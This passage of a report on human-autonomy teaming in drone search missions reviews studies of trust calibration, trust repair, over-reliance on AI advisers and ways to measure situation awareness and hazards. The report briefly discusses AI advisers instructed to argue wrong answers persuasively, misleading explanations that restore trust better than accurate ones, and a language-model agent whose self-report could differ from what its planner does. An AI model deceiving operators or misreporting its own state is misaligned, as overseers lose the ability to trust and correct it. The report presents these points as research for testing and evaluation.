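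The calibration training was judged by whether trust stayed high, but showing that it improved calibration would require comparing each crew's trust with how often the pilot was right. Trust might have stayed high because warned crews understood the pilot better, or because they became more forgiving.

### Repairing trust after an error

Designers have also tried making the machine apologise. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan. They pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared a robot's attempts to repair trust with no attempt. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was, in Esterwood's words, "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

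Repeated errors make trust harder to repair. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and then offered an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After three mistakes, none of these fully restored its perceived trustworthiness. In another experiment, reported in *Robot Broken Promise?*, a robot that broke a promise lost more trust than one that gave a general apology.

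The reason a partner gives for putting someone at risk also affects how far trust recovers. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a human or robotic partner exposed participants to a hazard, then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The failed-detection explanation restored all the measured dimensions of trustworthiness, while the fastest-route explanation restored only perceptions of ability. The results were the same for human and robotic partners.

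If a drone's software took a shortcut to save time, an accurate explanation is less likely to restore the pilot's trust than a misleading one. A designer who tested explanations by how much trust they restored might therefore choose the misleading one. Restoring trust is also the wrong aim if the fault is still there. The pilot needs to know what failed, under what conditions it could fail again, and whether anyone has fixed it.

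### Advisers that can argue

Language models can defend a wrong answer fluently, which makes it harder for people to calibrate their trust in them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser. The researchers instructed the AI adviser to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never.

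In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the final question, an AI adviser that had always been right shifted their confidence 14 points further towards its position than one that had been right half the time. Across the experiments with feedback, people accepted the advice of consistently helpful models 67% of the time and of consistently unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, the helpful and unhelpful models were about equally persuasive, at 38% and 48%. People tended to rely on the AI heavily from the start and relied on it less only after seeing it make mistakes.

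A drone's pilot receives feedback on some of its functions but not others. The pilot can see on the map if the drone flies to the wrong place, but may never find out if it misses a boat and reports the area clear. Experience alone could therefore calibrate the pilot's trust in the drone's navigation while leaving their trust in its detections too high.

A conversational interface can worsen overtrust without changing how much trust people report. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with some experience of AI to check 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The detection software was right on 14 alerts and wrong on six. One group saw only the software's verdicts, the second could also explore explanations on a dashboard, and the third could ask a chatbot about the same evidence. The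 chatbot ran on Llama 3.1, a 2024 model.

| Average result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to its answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and it was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Made the correct decision | 62% | 74% | 71% |

The dashboard and chatbot groups had almost identical trust scores, at 4.20 and 4.23, but the chatbot group kept their own correct answers much less often than the dashboard group. People with the chatbot were right 71% of the time, compared with 70% if they had accepted every verdict, so they added almost nothing as a check on the software. The statistical tests compare all three groups at once, so the difference between the dashboard and the chatbot is less certain than the effect of explanations on people's behaviour.

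Reviewing a machine's answer is also a different decision from letting the machine act alone, and people can make opposite mistakes in the two cases. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 expert quiz players who competed alongside 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1. On some questions an agent could answer without consulting its team, but the team could mute it for the rest of the game. On others, the players gave their own answer, saw two agents' answers and then decided.

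Muting an agent helped eight of the nine teams, but 73% of the decisions to mute came later than they should have, often after the agent had already lost points. When reviewing answers, the players were slightly too sceptical. They missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct answer, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of cases. But when one agent agreed with their wrong answer, they failed to adopt a correct answer from the other agent 64.5% of the time. When people and AI disagreed, the agents' stated confidence was barely better than chance at showing who was right.

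A pilot who gives a drone a general directive delegates in the same way. A simulator test in which pilots approve or reject individual manoeuvres may therefore provide little evidence of how soon they would take control from a drone that has started to fail.

### Questionnaires, behaviour and body signals

Of these methods, only questionnaires ask people directly about their trust. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test, a nine-item questionnaire for military testing. It asks operators how well they understand a system and how well they think it performs. Operators can rate both highly and still be wrong on both counts. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) cautions that existing trust surveys come from research on human teams or automation and may miss what is distinctive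 about human-autonomy teams. Results can also depend on which questionnaire is used. Johnson and colleagues found a large effect with one statement but no reliable effect with a longer set.

Behaviour is closer to what affects safety. Testers can record which actions a pilot accepts, how often the pilot checks the drone, and how quickly they take over. But testers can't tell from behaviour alone why the pilot acted that way. A pilot might accept a route because they trust it or because they have no time to check it. The National Academies point out that many studies define trust as reliance or compliance, which makes it impossible to find out how trust differs from either.

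Over-reliance is also hard to judge from behaviour when a machine is very reliable, because it makes few errors for people to accept. A drone that is right 99% of the time would have to propose about 2,000 actions to produce the 20 wrong ones in the earlier table. Testers can get enough errors sooner by inserting them in a simulator, but inserting too many will make pilots warier than they would be in service.

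Physiological signals could provide a continuous measure of trust without interrupting the pilot. A study led by Scielzo, of the training and simulation company CAE, combined readings from a wrist-worn device with performance measures and records of how people used an interface. It identified measures that predicted both trust and performance. Eye movements may also indicate trust. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, a NASA study, began with earlier observations suggesting that people look less at automation they trust more.

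Physiological and behavioral signals of trust are ambiguous. A pilot's heart rate also rises with workload, fear and hard turns, and a pilot may ignore a display because another task is more urgent. To interpret a signal as trust, researchers have to check it against another measure. If that measure is a questionnaire, its faults carry over into how they interpret the signal.

### Evidence from military crews

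Direct measurements of pilots' trust in autonomous aircraft are much scarcer than measurements from students. Some of the closest field evidence comes from ground vehicles. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues describe a 2020 US Army experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, in which soldiers in crewed vehicles worked with armed uncrewed ones. The researchers measured team trust during live-fire gunnery and training exercises, which shows that testers can collect such data in realistic conditions. Unlike a pilot, however, a ground crew that becomes unsure of its robot can often stop.

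Researchers have also followed fighter pilots' trust in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in the field. This system takes control when it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls up, and hands control back. Because the system has one narrow job, pilots' trust in it provides little evidence about how they would judge a separate aircraft that chooses its own tactics.

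Officials' and researchers' opinions are a different kind of evidence from measurements of trust. Lieutenant General Cropsey's warning about too much data is about operators' workload, not their trust. Lyons and colleagues' view that pilots would hesitate to replace a trusted wingman with a drone is a plausible opinion. The October 2026 flight, in which an F-22 pilot directed a drone, doesn't show that the pilot trusted the drone, because the test required the pilot to rely on it.

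Future trials could fairly easily measure how well calibrated pilots' trust is. Before giving a directive, the pilot would estimate how likely the drone was to do what they meant, and the testers would record whether it did. If pilots said 90% on 100 occasions and the drone did what they meant on only 70 of them, they trusted it too much. Sorting the results by task and weather would show when this happens. Making the estimates would take some of the pilot's attention, so testers would probably want to collect most of them in simulators.

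### Are trusted systems safer?

One reason to build trust in a reliable machine is that people use the machines they trust, and a machine can't prevent accidents if nobody uses it. Trust can also save a busy pilot from checking every message. But trust makes people accept the machine's mistakes too.

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, found that those who trusted the system more were more likely to take its advice when it was right and they were wrong. They were also less likely to keep their own correct judgement when the system was wrong. The study reports that trust explained 24% and 21% of the variation in these behaviours, but its own test statistics imply only about 6% and 4%.

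The harm caused by trust therefore depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose pilots accept 60% of a drone's wrong actions, as in the earlier table. If the drone is right 99% of the time, six wrong actions will go ahead in every 1,000 proposals. If bad weather reduces its reliability to 80%, the number rises to 120. The pilots could report the same trust in both conditions, so measuring their trust wouldn't be enough to detect this twentyfold increase. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust their system, and that trust was dangerous because the system could misclassify friendly aircraft.

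A trust score describes the person, so it can support a claim about the team's safety only when assessors pair it with the machine's reliability in the same conditions. They also need to know how people act on that trust, because Nguyen and colleagues found that two groups with nearly the same score can behave very differently.

Defenders of trust-building can reply that leaving machines unused also creates risk. Lee and See describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost some of their benefits. The loss can be worse in aviation. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a drone pilot who ignores a valid warning of radio jamming may lose the aircraft. A pilot who rejected all 100 proposals in the earlier table would have an over-reliance rate of zero but would also miss 80 correct actions.

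This reply is correct, so assessors have to consider what happens when the person rejects an action. Compared with a pilot who accepts everything, the pilot in the table stops eight wrong actions and blocks 12 right ones. That review makes the team safer only if carrying out a wrong action does, on average, more than 1.5 times as much harm as blocking a right one. For a weapon release, the ratio is probably far higher, so even a mediocre reviewer is worth having. For a last-second manoeuvre to avoid a collision, blocking the right action could kill the crew, which is a good reason to let the ground collision system act without the pilot's approval.

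## Measuring what the team knows

To reliably stop a drone's wrong proposals, the pilot reviewing them must know enough about the situation to recognise them. Testers can check what the pilot knows by pausing a simulated mission, asking the pilot what is happening and comparing the answers with the truth. They can check the drone's computer during the same pause. Before the test, they need a list of the information each team member must have.

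### From goals to questions

Goal-directed task analysis produces this list. In *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) explain that analysts usually start by interviewing people who know the job. The analysts arrange the job's goals in a hierarchy and identify the decisions each goal requires. For each decision, they ask what the person doing the job must perceive, understand and project, which are Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

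In the search for the missing boat, one of the pilot's goals is to keep aircraft A and B at least 500 metres apart, and one decision is whether B can go north now.

| Level | What the pilot needs to know | How soon or how far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perceive | A's last reported position, and whether its link is working | Within ten seconds of the link failing, because A then turns |
| 2. Understand | Whether A may have left the route on the display | Before sending B anywhere |
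| 3. Project | Where A could be when B crosses its path | For the next two minutes |

The right-hand column gives the deadlines missing from the earlier table of who depends on whom. The pilot's display would have missed the deadline in the first row, because it gave no warning until the link had been down for 60 seconds.

The analyst then does the same for A and B. Items on more than one list are the shared requirements, and testers should score each member only on its own list.

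*Modeling and Measuring Situation Awareness in Individuals and Teams*, by Gonzalez, Saner and colleagues, describes using one list of facts both to design a display and to write the questions that test it. This saves work, but any fact the analysts forget will be missing from both the display and the test. The risk is greater with new kinds of aircraft, because the experts may never have directed a drone that chooses its own route.

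The final step is to turn each requirement into a probe, a question whose answer testers can mark. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* recommends that probes be relevant, clear and easy to mark right or wrong. For example, "Is A flying north, east, south or west?" meets these criteria, but "Is A doing what you expected?" does not.

### Freezing the mission, or asking while it runs

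Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is the best-known way to use probes. It works like this:

1. The tester stops the simulation without warning and blanks the displays.
2. Each member answers questions about that moment without talking to the others.
3. The simulation resumes.
4. The tester marks the answers against a record of what was true when it stopped.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examines 14 earlier reviews that together covered at least 477 studies. It recommends 10 to 15 questions per freeze and at least two or three freezes per scenario, at random times three to six minutes apart. Freezes should not occur in the first three minutes or last more than two minutes. Participants should also do three to five practice runs so that the method doesn't confuse them.

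The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the mission running and the displays visible. The tester asks whether the pilot is ready for a question, and the pilot can put it off. Once the pilot is ready, the tester asks one question and records the answer and how long it took. A quick, correct answer suggests that the pilot either knew the fact or knew where to look.

Whether the display is hidden or visible during questions affects awareness scores. Gonzalez and colleagues describe an experiment in which people played a computer simulation over several days. When the display was hidden, their scores improved with practice and their working memory predicted the scores. Neither was true when the display was visible. This suggests that SAGAT partly tests memory, although Moens and colleagues report a meta-analysis that found no link between SAGAT scores and working memory.

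Hiding the display is the better test if the pilot would have to react from memory. If there would be time to look something up, leaving the display visible better measures how well the pilot and the display work together. The pilot in the search would have got A's heading wrong either way, because the display was wrong too.

### Asking people to rate themselves

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is much easier to run. After the mission, operators rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had to give. The usual score is:

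SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

A pilot who rates these at 6, 5 and 4 out of 7 scores 5. Testers can ask the same questions about any aircraft and don't need to know what was true during the mission.

But a pilot can be confidently wrong. Moens and colleagues report that most studies found no significant correlation between SART and probe scores, and that self-ratings seem to reflect confidence and workload. In one study that recorded both the accuracy of people's answers and their confidence in them, SART scores rose with confidence but fell as accuracy increased.

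The outcome of a mission can also affect the ratings. The boat search ended without a collision, so a pilot who never learned how close the aircraft had come might rate their own awareness highly. The Patriot operators who agreed that an F/A-18 was a missile might also have rated their awareness highly before they learned what they had hit.

Green and colleagues think self-ratings may be enough for equipment that could affect awareness but isn't meant to improve it. That seems too lenient for a human-autonomy team, where being confidently wrong about the situation is one of the main dangers. Self-ratings are more useful alongside probes, because together they show which facts the pilot is wrong about but doesn't doubt.

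### Injecting a disruption

A team can answer questions well but fail to pass on what its members know. Jamie Gorman, Nancy Cooke and Jennifer Winner instead defined a team's awareness as "coordinated perceptions and coordinated actions" (quoted in Saner, Bolstad and colleagues, 2009, *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*). Their method, Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams (CAST), tests how a team responds to an unexpected problem that its members have to solve together.

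For the search team, a tester could cut A's link without warning while the pilot was preparing to send B north. The tester would then record:

- who noticed the problem first-hand, such as A's computer or the pilot
- who told whom
- who acted, and whether the actions fitted together
- whether the team kept the aircraft apart

The tester compares this record with what the disruption required. In the original example, CAST would have exposed the failure without anyone being questioned. CAST also suits machines, because their messages and manoeuvres count in the same way as a person's.

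The weakness of CAST is that a team can succeed by luck. If the pilot had happened to keep B in reserve for another minute, the aircraft would have stayed apart even though the pilot misunderstood the situation. A good outcome is therefore stronger evidence if the record also shows that the right information reached the right member beforehand.

### How much the probes can be trusted

Endsley has compared SAGAT with SPAM across many published studies. Moens and colleagues give most of the figures below. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) report the correlations in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* and criticise how Endsley calculated them.

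| Endsley's comparison | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Studies in which the method detected a difference that theory predicted | 85.5% | 64% |
| Studies in which asking the questions harmed performance or workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |
| Average correlation with performance, counting only significant or nearly significant results | 0.46 | 0.41 |

SAGAT's detection rate rose to 94% in the 64 studies that used it as intended. SPAM may do worse partly because pilots can delay a question until they are less busy, so the tester learns least about the busiest moments, which matter most. Surprisingly, stopping the whole mission seems to disturb performance less than asking one question while it runs. But 11 studies are few, and failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none.

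The correlations are less reliable. Endsley gave a paper the full score for predicting performance if at least one of its correlations was significant, no matter how many were not, and left the clearly non-significant ones out of the averages. Bakdash and colleagues reanalyzed 38 of the papers using all 241 correlations reported in detail, and the average fell from 0.46 to 0.29. At the lower average, awareness accounted for about 8% of the variation in performance (0.29 squared), compared with 21% at the higher one.

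Small samples make this way of counting especially misleading. The typical study had 24 participants, which gives only a 41% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.29. A paper that tested three such correlations independently would have a 79% chance of getting at least one significant result, and would then receive full marks. The lower average is also imprecise, because ten of the 38 papers treated repeated measurements of the same people as if they came from different people.

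A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), also found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and performance. Testers still can't use performance as a substitute for measuring awareness, because a pilot may get through a mission unharmed with a poor understanding of the situation, or understand it well and still make a clumsy turn.

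Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as the best current method when testers follow the published procedure. They acknowledge that the evidence for its validity comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented it, though these reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. *Measuring situation awareness in health care providers* reviewed 15 instruments and recommended none as the most suitable, because high-quality evidence was lacking.

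Beyond these averages, probes are useful for a team of people and machines because they can identify specific errors. A probe can show that the pilot had A's heading wrong at a particular moment, so an engineer knows what to fix, whereas a self-rating of 5 wouldn't identify that error.

### Probing the machine

Moens and colleagues point out that non-human agents are hard to question. But in a simulator, testers may have better access to a machine than to a person, because they can save the machine's internal state without interrupting it.

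There is at least one precedent, a computer model of a military commander described by Gonzalez and colleagues. It was built on ACT-R, the same framework as the synthetic pilot. It took in information from a simulated battlefield, updated its picture of the situation and predicted what enemy units might do. Its developers scored it with SAGAT, as they would a person, and showed that the method could work on software. But they still lacked the human answers needed to check whether the model's awareness resembled a commander's.

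For aircraft A, testers could save the state of its computer each time they froze the mission to question the pilot.

| Question | What testers read from A | What they compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Where is A, and where is it going? | Its logged position and planned route | Its true position, and the path it then flies |
| Is that object a boat? | Its confidence score | What the object is |
| Does the pilot know that A has turned? | Whether A has registered that its report arrived | The pilot's own answer during the same freeze |

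Testers can check A's confidence over many detections, just as they can check a pilot's estimates of what a drone will do. When A is 80% confident, it should be right about 80% of the time. To mark a single answer right or wrong, testers should use the threshold A acts on. If A reports a boat only when its confidence is above 70%, a confidence of 65% counts as "not a boat".

The last row concerns A's model of the pilot. The truth here is what the pilot believes, so testers can learn it only by questioning the pilot. A's software may contain nothing to compare with the pilot's answer, which is itself a finding if A's job requires it to track whether the pilot is up to date.

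All the records must refer to the same moment. If A is moving at 40 metres per second, a three-second difference between two clocks shifts its apparent position by 120 metres, which could make a correct answer look wrong.

A logged fact counts as knowledge only if A can use it to choose its actions. Testers can check this by changing the logged value in a simulator. If they set the fuel reading to 10 minutes of fuel and A still begins a 30-minute search leg, the reading isn't influencing the plan.

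Software that learns from data is harder to inspect because it may not store a fact such as "the pilot is busy" anywhere testers can read. Testers may have to infer what it represents by changing the situation and watching what it does. An agent built on a language model can answer questions in words, but its answers are more like a person's self-rating than a log of the system's internal state. It might describe the right route while its planner follows another.

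### Ten probes and three totals

In this invented test, the simulation freezes 15 seconds after A loses its link, just as the pilot is about to send B north. Testers give the pilot ten true/false statements and work out A's answers from its logged state.

| Subject of the statement | Pilot | Aircraft A |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary of A's search area | Right | Right |
| The ground A has already searched | Right | Right |
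| Whether A has 30 minutes of fuel left | Right | Right |
| Whether A's camera is working | Right | Right |
| The colour of the missing boat | Right | Right |
| What A does after ten seconds without a link | Right | Right |
| Whether B is about to leave its reserve position | Right | Wrong |
| Whether A's link is working | Wrong | Right |
| Which way A is heading | Wrong | Right |
| Which way the current is running | Wrong | Wrong |

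The pilot is right on seven and A on eight. An assessor could summarise the team's results in several ways:

| Total | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both gave the same answer | 7 of 10 | How often do the two pictures match, whether or not they are true? |
| Both were right | 6 of 10 | How much accurate knowledge do they share? |
| At least one was right | 9 of 10 | How much accurate information does the team already have somewhere? |

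Raw agreement is higher than accurate shared knowledge because it includes the current, which both members have wrong. If they compared notes, they would find their three disagreements but have no reason to question the current.

Better communication could help on three subjects, the difference between nine and six, because on each of them one member has the right answer and could in principle pass it to the other. No message between the members can correct what they believe about the current, so the team needs a new measurement or another source. The figure of nine assumes that the team adopts the right answer when its members disagree, but the pilot might trust the display over A.

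A claim that either member could take over the other's work would need the figure of six, while a claim that the team has enough sensors would need the figure of nine. Raw agreement can't support a claim about knowledge, though low agreement would be a sign that the members are likely to surprise each other.

True/false statements also reward guessing. A pilot who knew four answers and guessed the other six would get seven right on average, the same score as the pilot here. Asking for a heading or a mark on a map makes lucky answers much rarer.

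The sum of individual scores doesn't show how many questions both teammates got right. The health-care review found studies that reported team awareness as this sum. If the pilot and A each answer ten questions, and the pilot gets seven right and A gets eight, the sum is 15 out of 20. But the number they both get right could be anywhere from five to seven, depending on how many of the same questions they miss.

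### Shared awareness in a rescue exercise

Saner and colleagues tried to measure accurate shared awareness in a US military course on rescuing missing or captured people. The 17 participants worked in four separate groups: Army, Navy, special operations and a joint group meant to coordinate the others. Exercise staff introduced incidents, such as a capsized fishing boat, and the participants had to share the information by email, chat and other means.

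The researchers stopped each of five scenarios three times and asked seven questions. The first was how many incidents the participant knew of. The others concerned the details of each incident, such as who was in charge of the rescue and how great the threat was. For each question, the researchers compared every possible pair of participants using this formula, in which *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the proportions that the two people got right:

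similarity = 1 − |*p*₁ − *p*₂| / (*p*₁ + *p*₂)

If one person scores 0.8 and the other 0.4, their similarity is 1 − 0.4/1.2, or about 0.67. If either scores zero, the researchers set the similarity to zero, so two people who know nothing don't count as sharing awareness.

The average across all seven questions was 0.60, but this ignored people who had the number of incidents wrong. Someone who reports four incidents when there are three has imagined a whole incident, yet can still score well on the details of the real ones. The researchers therefore dropped the first question from the average and used it as a correction. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two people's errors in counting incidents, as a proportion of the true number, their combined error is:

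*e* = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂²)

The researchers reduced each pair's similarity according to this error, and the average fell from 0.60 to 0.40. A similar correction lowered individual scores from 0.27 to 0.21. No participant answered everything correctly at any of the 15 stops.

The correction shows how easily agreement can overstate shared knowledge, but 0.40 is probably still too high. Two people can't share more correct facts than the less informed of them has, and the average individual score was 0.21. The formula compares how much two people got right on each question, not which incidents they got right. If two people each know the threat level of a different incident out of three, both score one-third and their similarity is a perfect 1, although they share no correct answer.

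The ten probes show the same problem. The formula gives a similarity of 0.93 when applied to the overall scores of 0.7 and 0.8, but an average of only 0.60 when applied to each probe separately, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. That average equals the share of probes that both got right. Testers should therefore score individual facts whenever they can. Saner and colleagues couldn't do this because the staff who recorded the correct answers were also running the exercise and had little time for detail.

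The combined error also has a flaw. The researchers wanted it to penalise pairs whose counts were wrong in opposite directions, but squaring removes the direction. A pair who both overcount by one incident get the same penalty as a pair in which one person overcounts by one and the other undercounts by one.

Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people close to the joint group shared less awareness over the whole exercise, perhaps because the other groups passed information among themselves. The finding is tentative because the pattern changed between scenarios and the 136 pairs came from only 17 people. Still, it suggests that testers should measure where information goes instead of relying on the organisation chart.

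### When one wrong answer outweighs the rest

The pilot in the ten-probe test got 70% right but was about to send B into A's path. A pilot who got only 50% right but knew that A's link was down and that A had turned east would have a safer team.

Saner and colleagues make the same point about a driver who watches signs, lights and traffic carefully but misses the one vehicle on a collision course. In *Situation awareness measurement*, Salmon cites friendly-fire deaths in Iraq, including those from the shooting down of the RAF Tornado, as a reason to measure operators' awareness accurately while engineers are still designing command systems. A missile crew in that position could know the state of its launchers, its orders and the position of every track, and still shoot down a friendly aircraft because it misidentified one track.

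Giving critical questions more weight only partly solves the problem. If the question about A's heading were worth five points and the other nine questions one each, the pilot would score seven out of 14. A pilot who got one more minor question right would score eight but still send B into A's path. It is better to decide before the test which facts are critical, then report how often the responsible member gets each one wrong.

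Whether a fact is critical depends on which team member needs it and when. The pilot doesn't need A's heading while B stays in reserve, but does need it when deciding where to send B. A has no information about B's departure, but this matters less because the pilot is responsible for keeping the two apart.

### How long a disagreement lasts

A freeze captures one moment, so it can miss some dangerous disagreements because they are short. In the original search, the pilot had A's heading wrong for 30 seconds. If a ten-minute simulation froze three times at random, there would be only about a 15% chance of a freeze during those 30 seconds.

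*From "Knowing What" to "Knowing When"* proposes adding measures of *situation awareness synchrony* to those of accuracy and similarity. Synchrony concerns when teammates become aware of something and how long their awareness differs. The paper is conceptual, so it doesn't establish how well such measures work.

A machine's log can show when its state changed, but it is harder to tell exactly when a person became aware of the change. Suppose A turns at second 10, and the pilot looks at a warning about the turn at second 18 and asks about A's new route at second 24. The pilot probably became aware of the turn between looking at the warning and asking the question, so the disagreement lasted between 8 and 14 seconds.

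Whether that is acceptable depends on how soon someone might act on the wrong picture. The pilot in the search sent B north 10 seconds after A turned. The disagreement would have ended in time to stop that order if it had lasted 8 seconds, but not if it had lasted 14.

#### Estimating awareness from gaze and behaviour

Eye tracking could give testers a continuous record without interrupting anyone. Moens and colleagues describe a review in which ten studies compared eye movements with scores on SAGAT or a variant of it. In four of them, at least one eye-movement measure, such as how often people looked at something, correlated significantly with those scores. In the same review, measures that people don't consciously control, such as blinking and pupil size, did not correlate with direct measures of awareness.

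Gaze mainly shows what a person has had a chance to perceive. The pilot in the search may have looked at A's route on the display, and an eye tracker would have recorded good attention even though the displayed route was out of date. Eye tracking is also less reliable in changing light, which is common in a cockpit.

Brain activity may reveal more about understanding and projection. Moens and colleagues found three studies that used electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, and all three reported positive correlations between EEG measures and probe scores. Heart rate is as ambiguous a sign of awareness as of trust. Work on such estimates continues, for example in *Predicting Situation Awareness From Physiological Signals* (Smith, T. C. Endsley and Clark, 2026). T. C. Endsley is not the Mica Endsley who developed SAGAT.

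Testers can also study behaviour. Trained observers rate awareness in operating theatres, but these ratings tend to be less reliable than their ratings of skills they can see directly, such as communication. Software that analyses speech or movement might do better, though Moens and colleagues describe these technologies as highly experimental.

For now, such estimates are best used to find moments that deserve a closer look. If the pilot hasn't looked at A's part of the display for a minute, a tester has good reason to ask the pilot about A, and the answer will be better evidence of what the pilot knows than the gaze data.

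### What these tests can miss

Testers can't safely freeze a real aircraft in flight, but they could ask questions over the radio, perhaps as part of an ordinary exchange with a controller. However, a question like "Confirm A's heading" might prompt the pilot to check A's link and discover the problem, which would change what the tester was trying to measure.

Freezes can do this too, since a pilot asked about the link in one freeze may watch it more closely afterwards. There is evidence that SAGAT doesn't harm performance, but Moens and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't settle whether it changes awareness. As a precaution, testers can save the most revealing questions for a crew's last freeze or ask different crews different questions.

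In the long military command exercise described in *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations*, a questionnaire appeared on each staff member's screen at two set times a day. This schedule is practical for a large headquarters, but fixed times let people prepare, and two samples a day would almost certainly miss a disagreement that lasts 30 seconds.

Green and colleagues report that military operational tests, the last ones before equipment enters service, measure awareness inconsistently and rarely objectively. They recommend that the requirement for a system meant to improve awareness state which level of awareness it will improve and how. Testers should then compare operators using the new system with operators using the old one. For a drone team, testers could record the machines' states in real flights, question the pilots in simulators, and check that pilots behave similarly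 in both.

Small samples remain a problem in simulators. To show with 95% confidence that pilots get a critical fact wrong less than 1% of the time, testers would need about 300 independent freezes without an error. At three freezes per mission, that is 100 missions. Repeated tests of the same few pilots would provide less evidence than the same number of independent freezes, because one pilot's answers tend to be similar.

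Even 300 perfect answers would cover only the situations in the test. If the link never failed during a freeze, testers would not learn whether pilots notice a lost link. Testers can simulate a rare event as often as they like, but only if someone has thought of it.

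## Finding hazards that arise between team members

Engineers usually look for dangerous events by asking what could break. In the search for the missing boat, the only failure was a brief loss of the radio link. To find a hazard like the one in that search, analysts have to examine how the team members' actions combine.

### Why failure analysis misses these hazards

In failure modes and effects analysis, an analyst lists each component, the ways it could fail and the effect of each failure. In fault tree analysis, the analyst writes an accident such as "A and B collide" at the top, works down to the failures that could cause it, and multiplies the probabilities of independent failures that would have to happen together.

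A failure modes analysis of the search team would include a reassuring entry for A's radio: if the link fails, A flies to a place with better reception and regains contact. The entry for the display would cover a frozen or blank screen. The pilot's order to B isn't a failure, so it would appear in neither entry.

A fault tree could make the hazard look much rarer than it is. Suppose A loses its link for more than ten seconds on one mission in 100, and the display malfunctions on one in 10,000. A tree that requires both failures puts the hazard at one in a million missions. But the display in the example worked correctly. If there is a one-in-20 chance that the pilot sends B across A's path during a dropout, the aircraft come too close on one mission in 2,000, which is 500 times the tree's estimate.

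An experienced analyst might think of the pilot's order and add it to the tree, but neither method would prompt them to. Robertson (2019), who analysed an uncrewed wingman for fighter pilots, argues that both methods calculate the probability of a component failing, which is different from preventing a hazard. Both methods are still useful for questions such as whether A needs a second radio.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

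System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents happen when the people and machines controlling a process fail to keep it within safe limits. Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook* that the method assumes unsafe interactions can cause accidents even when no component has failed.

Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues (2021), in *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, applied STPA to one operator supervising several drones. The operator sets the aims of the mission, software called the fleet controller proposes a plan, and the operator approves or denies it. The analysis has four steps:

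1. Define the losses and hazards. The losses here include a failed mission, a death or disabling injury, and a damaged drone. One of the hazards is that drones break the rules on how far apart they must fly.
2. Draw the control structure. This is a diagram of who controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. It also records each controller's responsibilities and its model of the situation.
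3. Identify unsafe control actions. For each command, the analyst considers four possibilities: nobody gives it when it is needed, somebody gives it when it is dangerous, it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. Work out causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about.

For example, the operator might approve a plan too late, when it no longer suits the mission. Johnson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. The plan might become urgent after it reaches the operator, without any alert. The fleet controller might revise its plan so often that the operator never finishes reviewing one. Or the plan might go out of date after the operator approves it but before the drones carry it out. The first two cases don't require any component to fail, and a slow radio link would be enough to cause the third.

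The full analysis produced 130 scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 questions for the designers. One question is who must make sure that an approved command is still appropriate if the drones execute it after a delay. A designer could easily assume that the operator does this while the operator assumes that the software does.

STPA applies the same steps to people and software, so it can show when automation replaces one kind of unsafe action with another. A 2016 study of automated parking systems, included in an MIT publication list, found that more automation reduced the effect of some driver errors but introduced new ones, along with possible errors by the automation. Highly automated designs had 50% more unsafe control actions to prevent.

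For the search team, an analyst using ordinary STPA might write, "The pilot sends B north when A is on its lost-link route." But to write this, the analyst must think of A's route while examining the pilot's command. *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (2014) added guidance for spotting conflicts between controllers. The first use of this guidance, on three driver-assistance systems, revealed conflicts that would have prevented the systems from working together on the road.

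### STPA-Teaming

STPA-Teaming extends the search for conflicts to whole teams. An analyst first draws a control structure that includes the links between controllers as well as their commands to the aircraft. Each controller has a model of its collaborators, and the analyst marks on the diagram where any of the nine dynamics of collaborative control apply, such as authority that passes from one controller to another or a link that can break.

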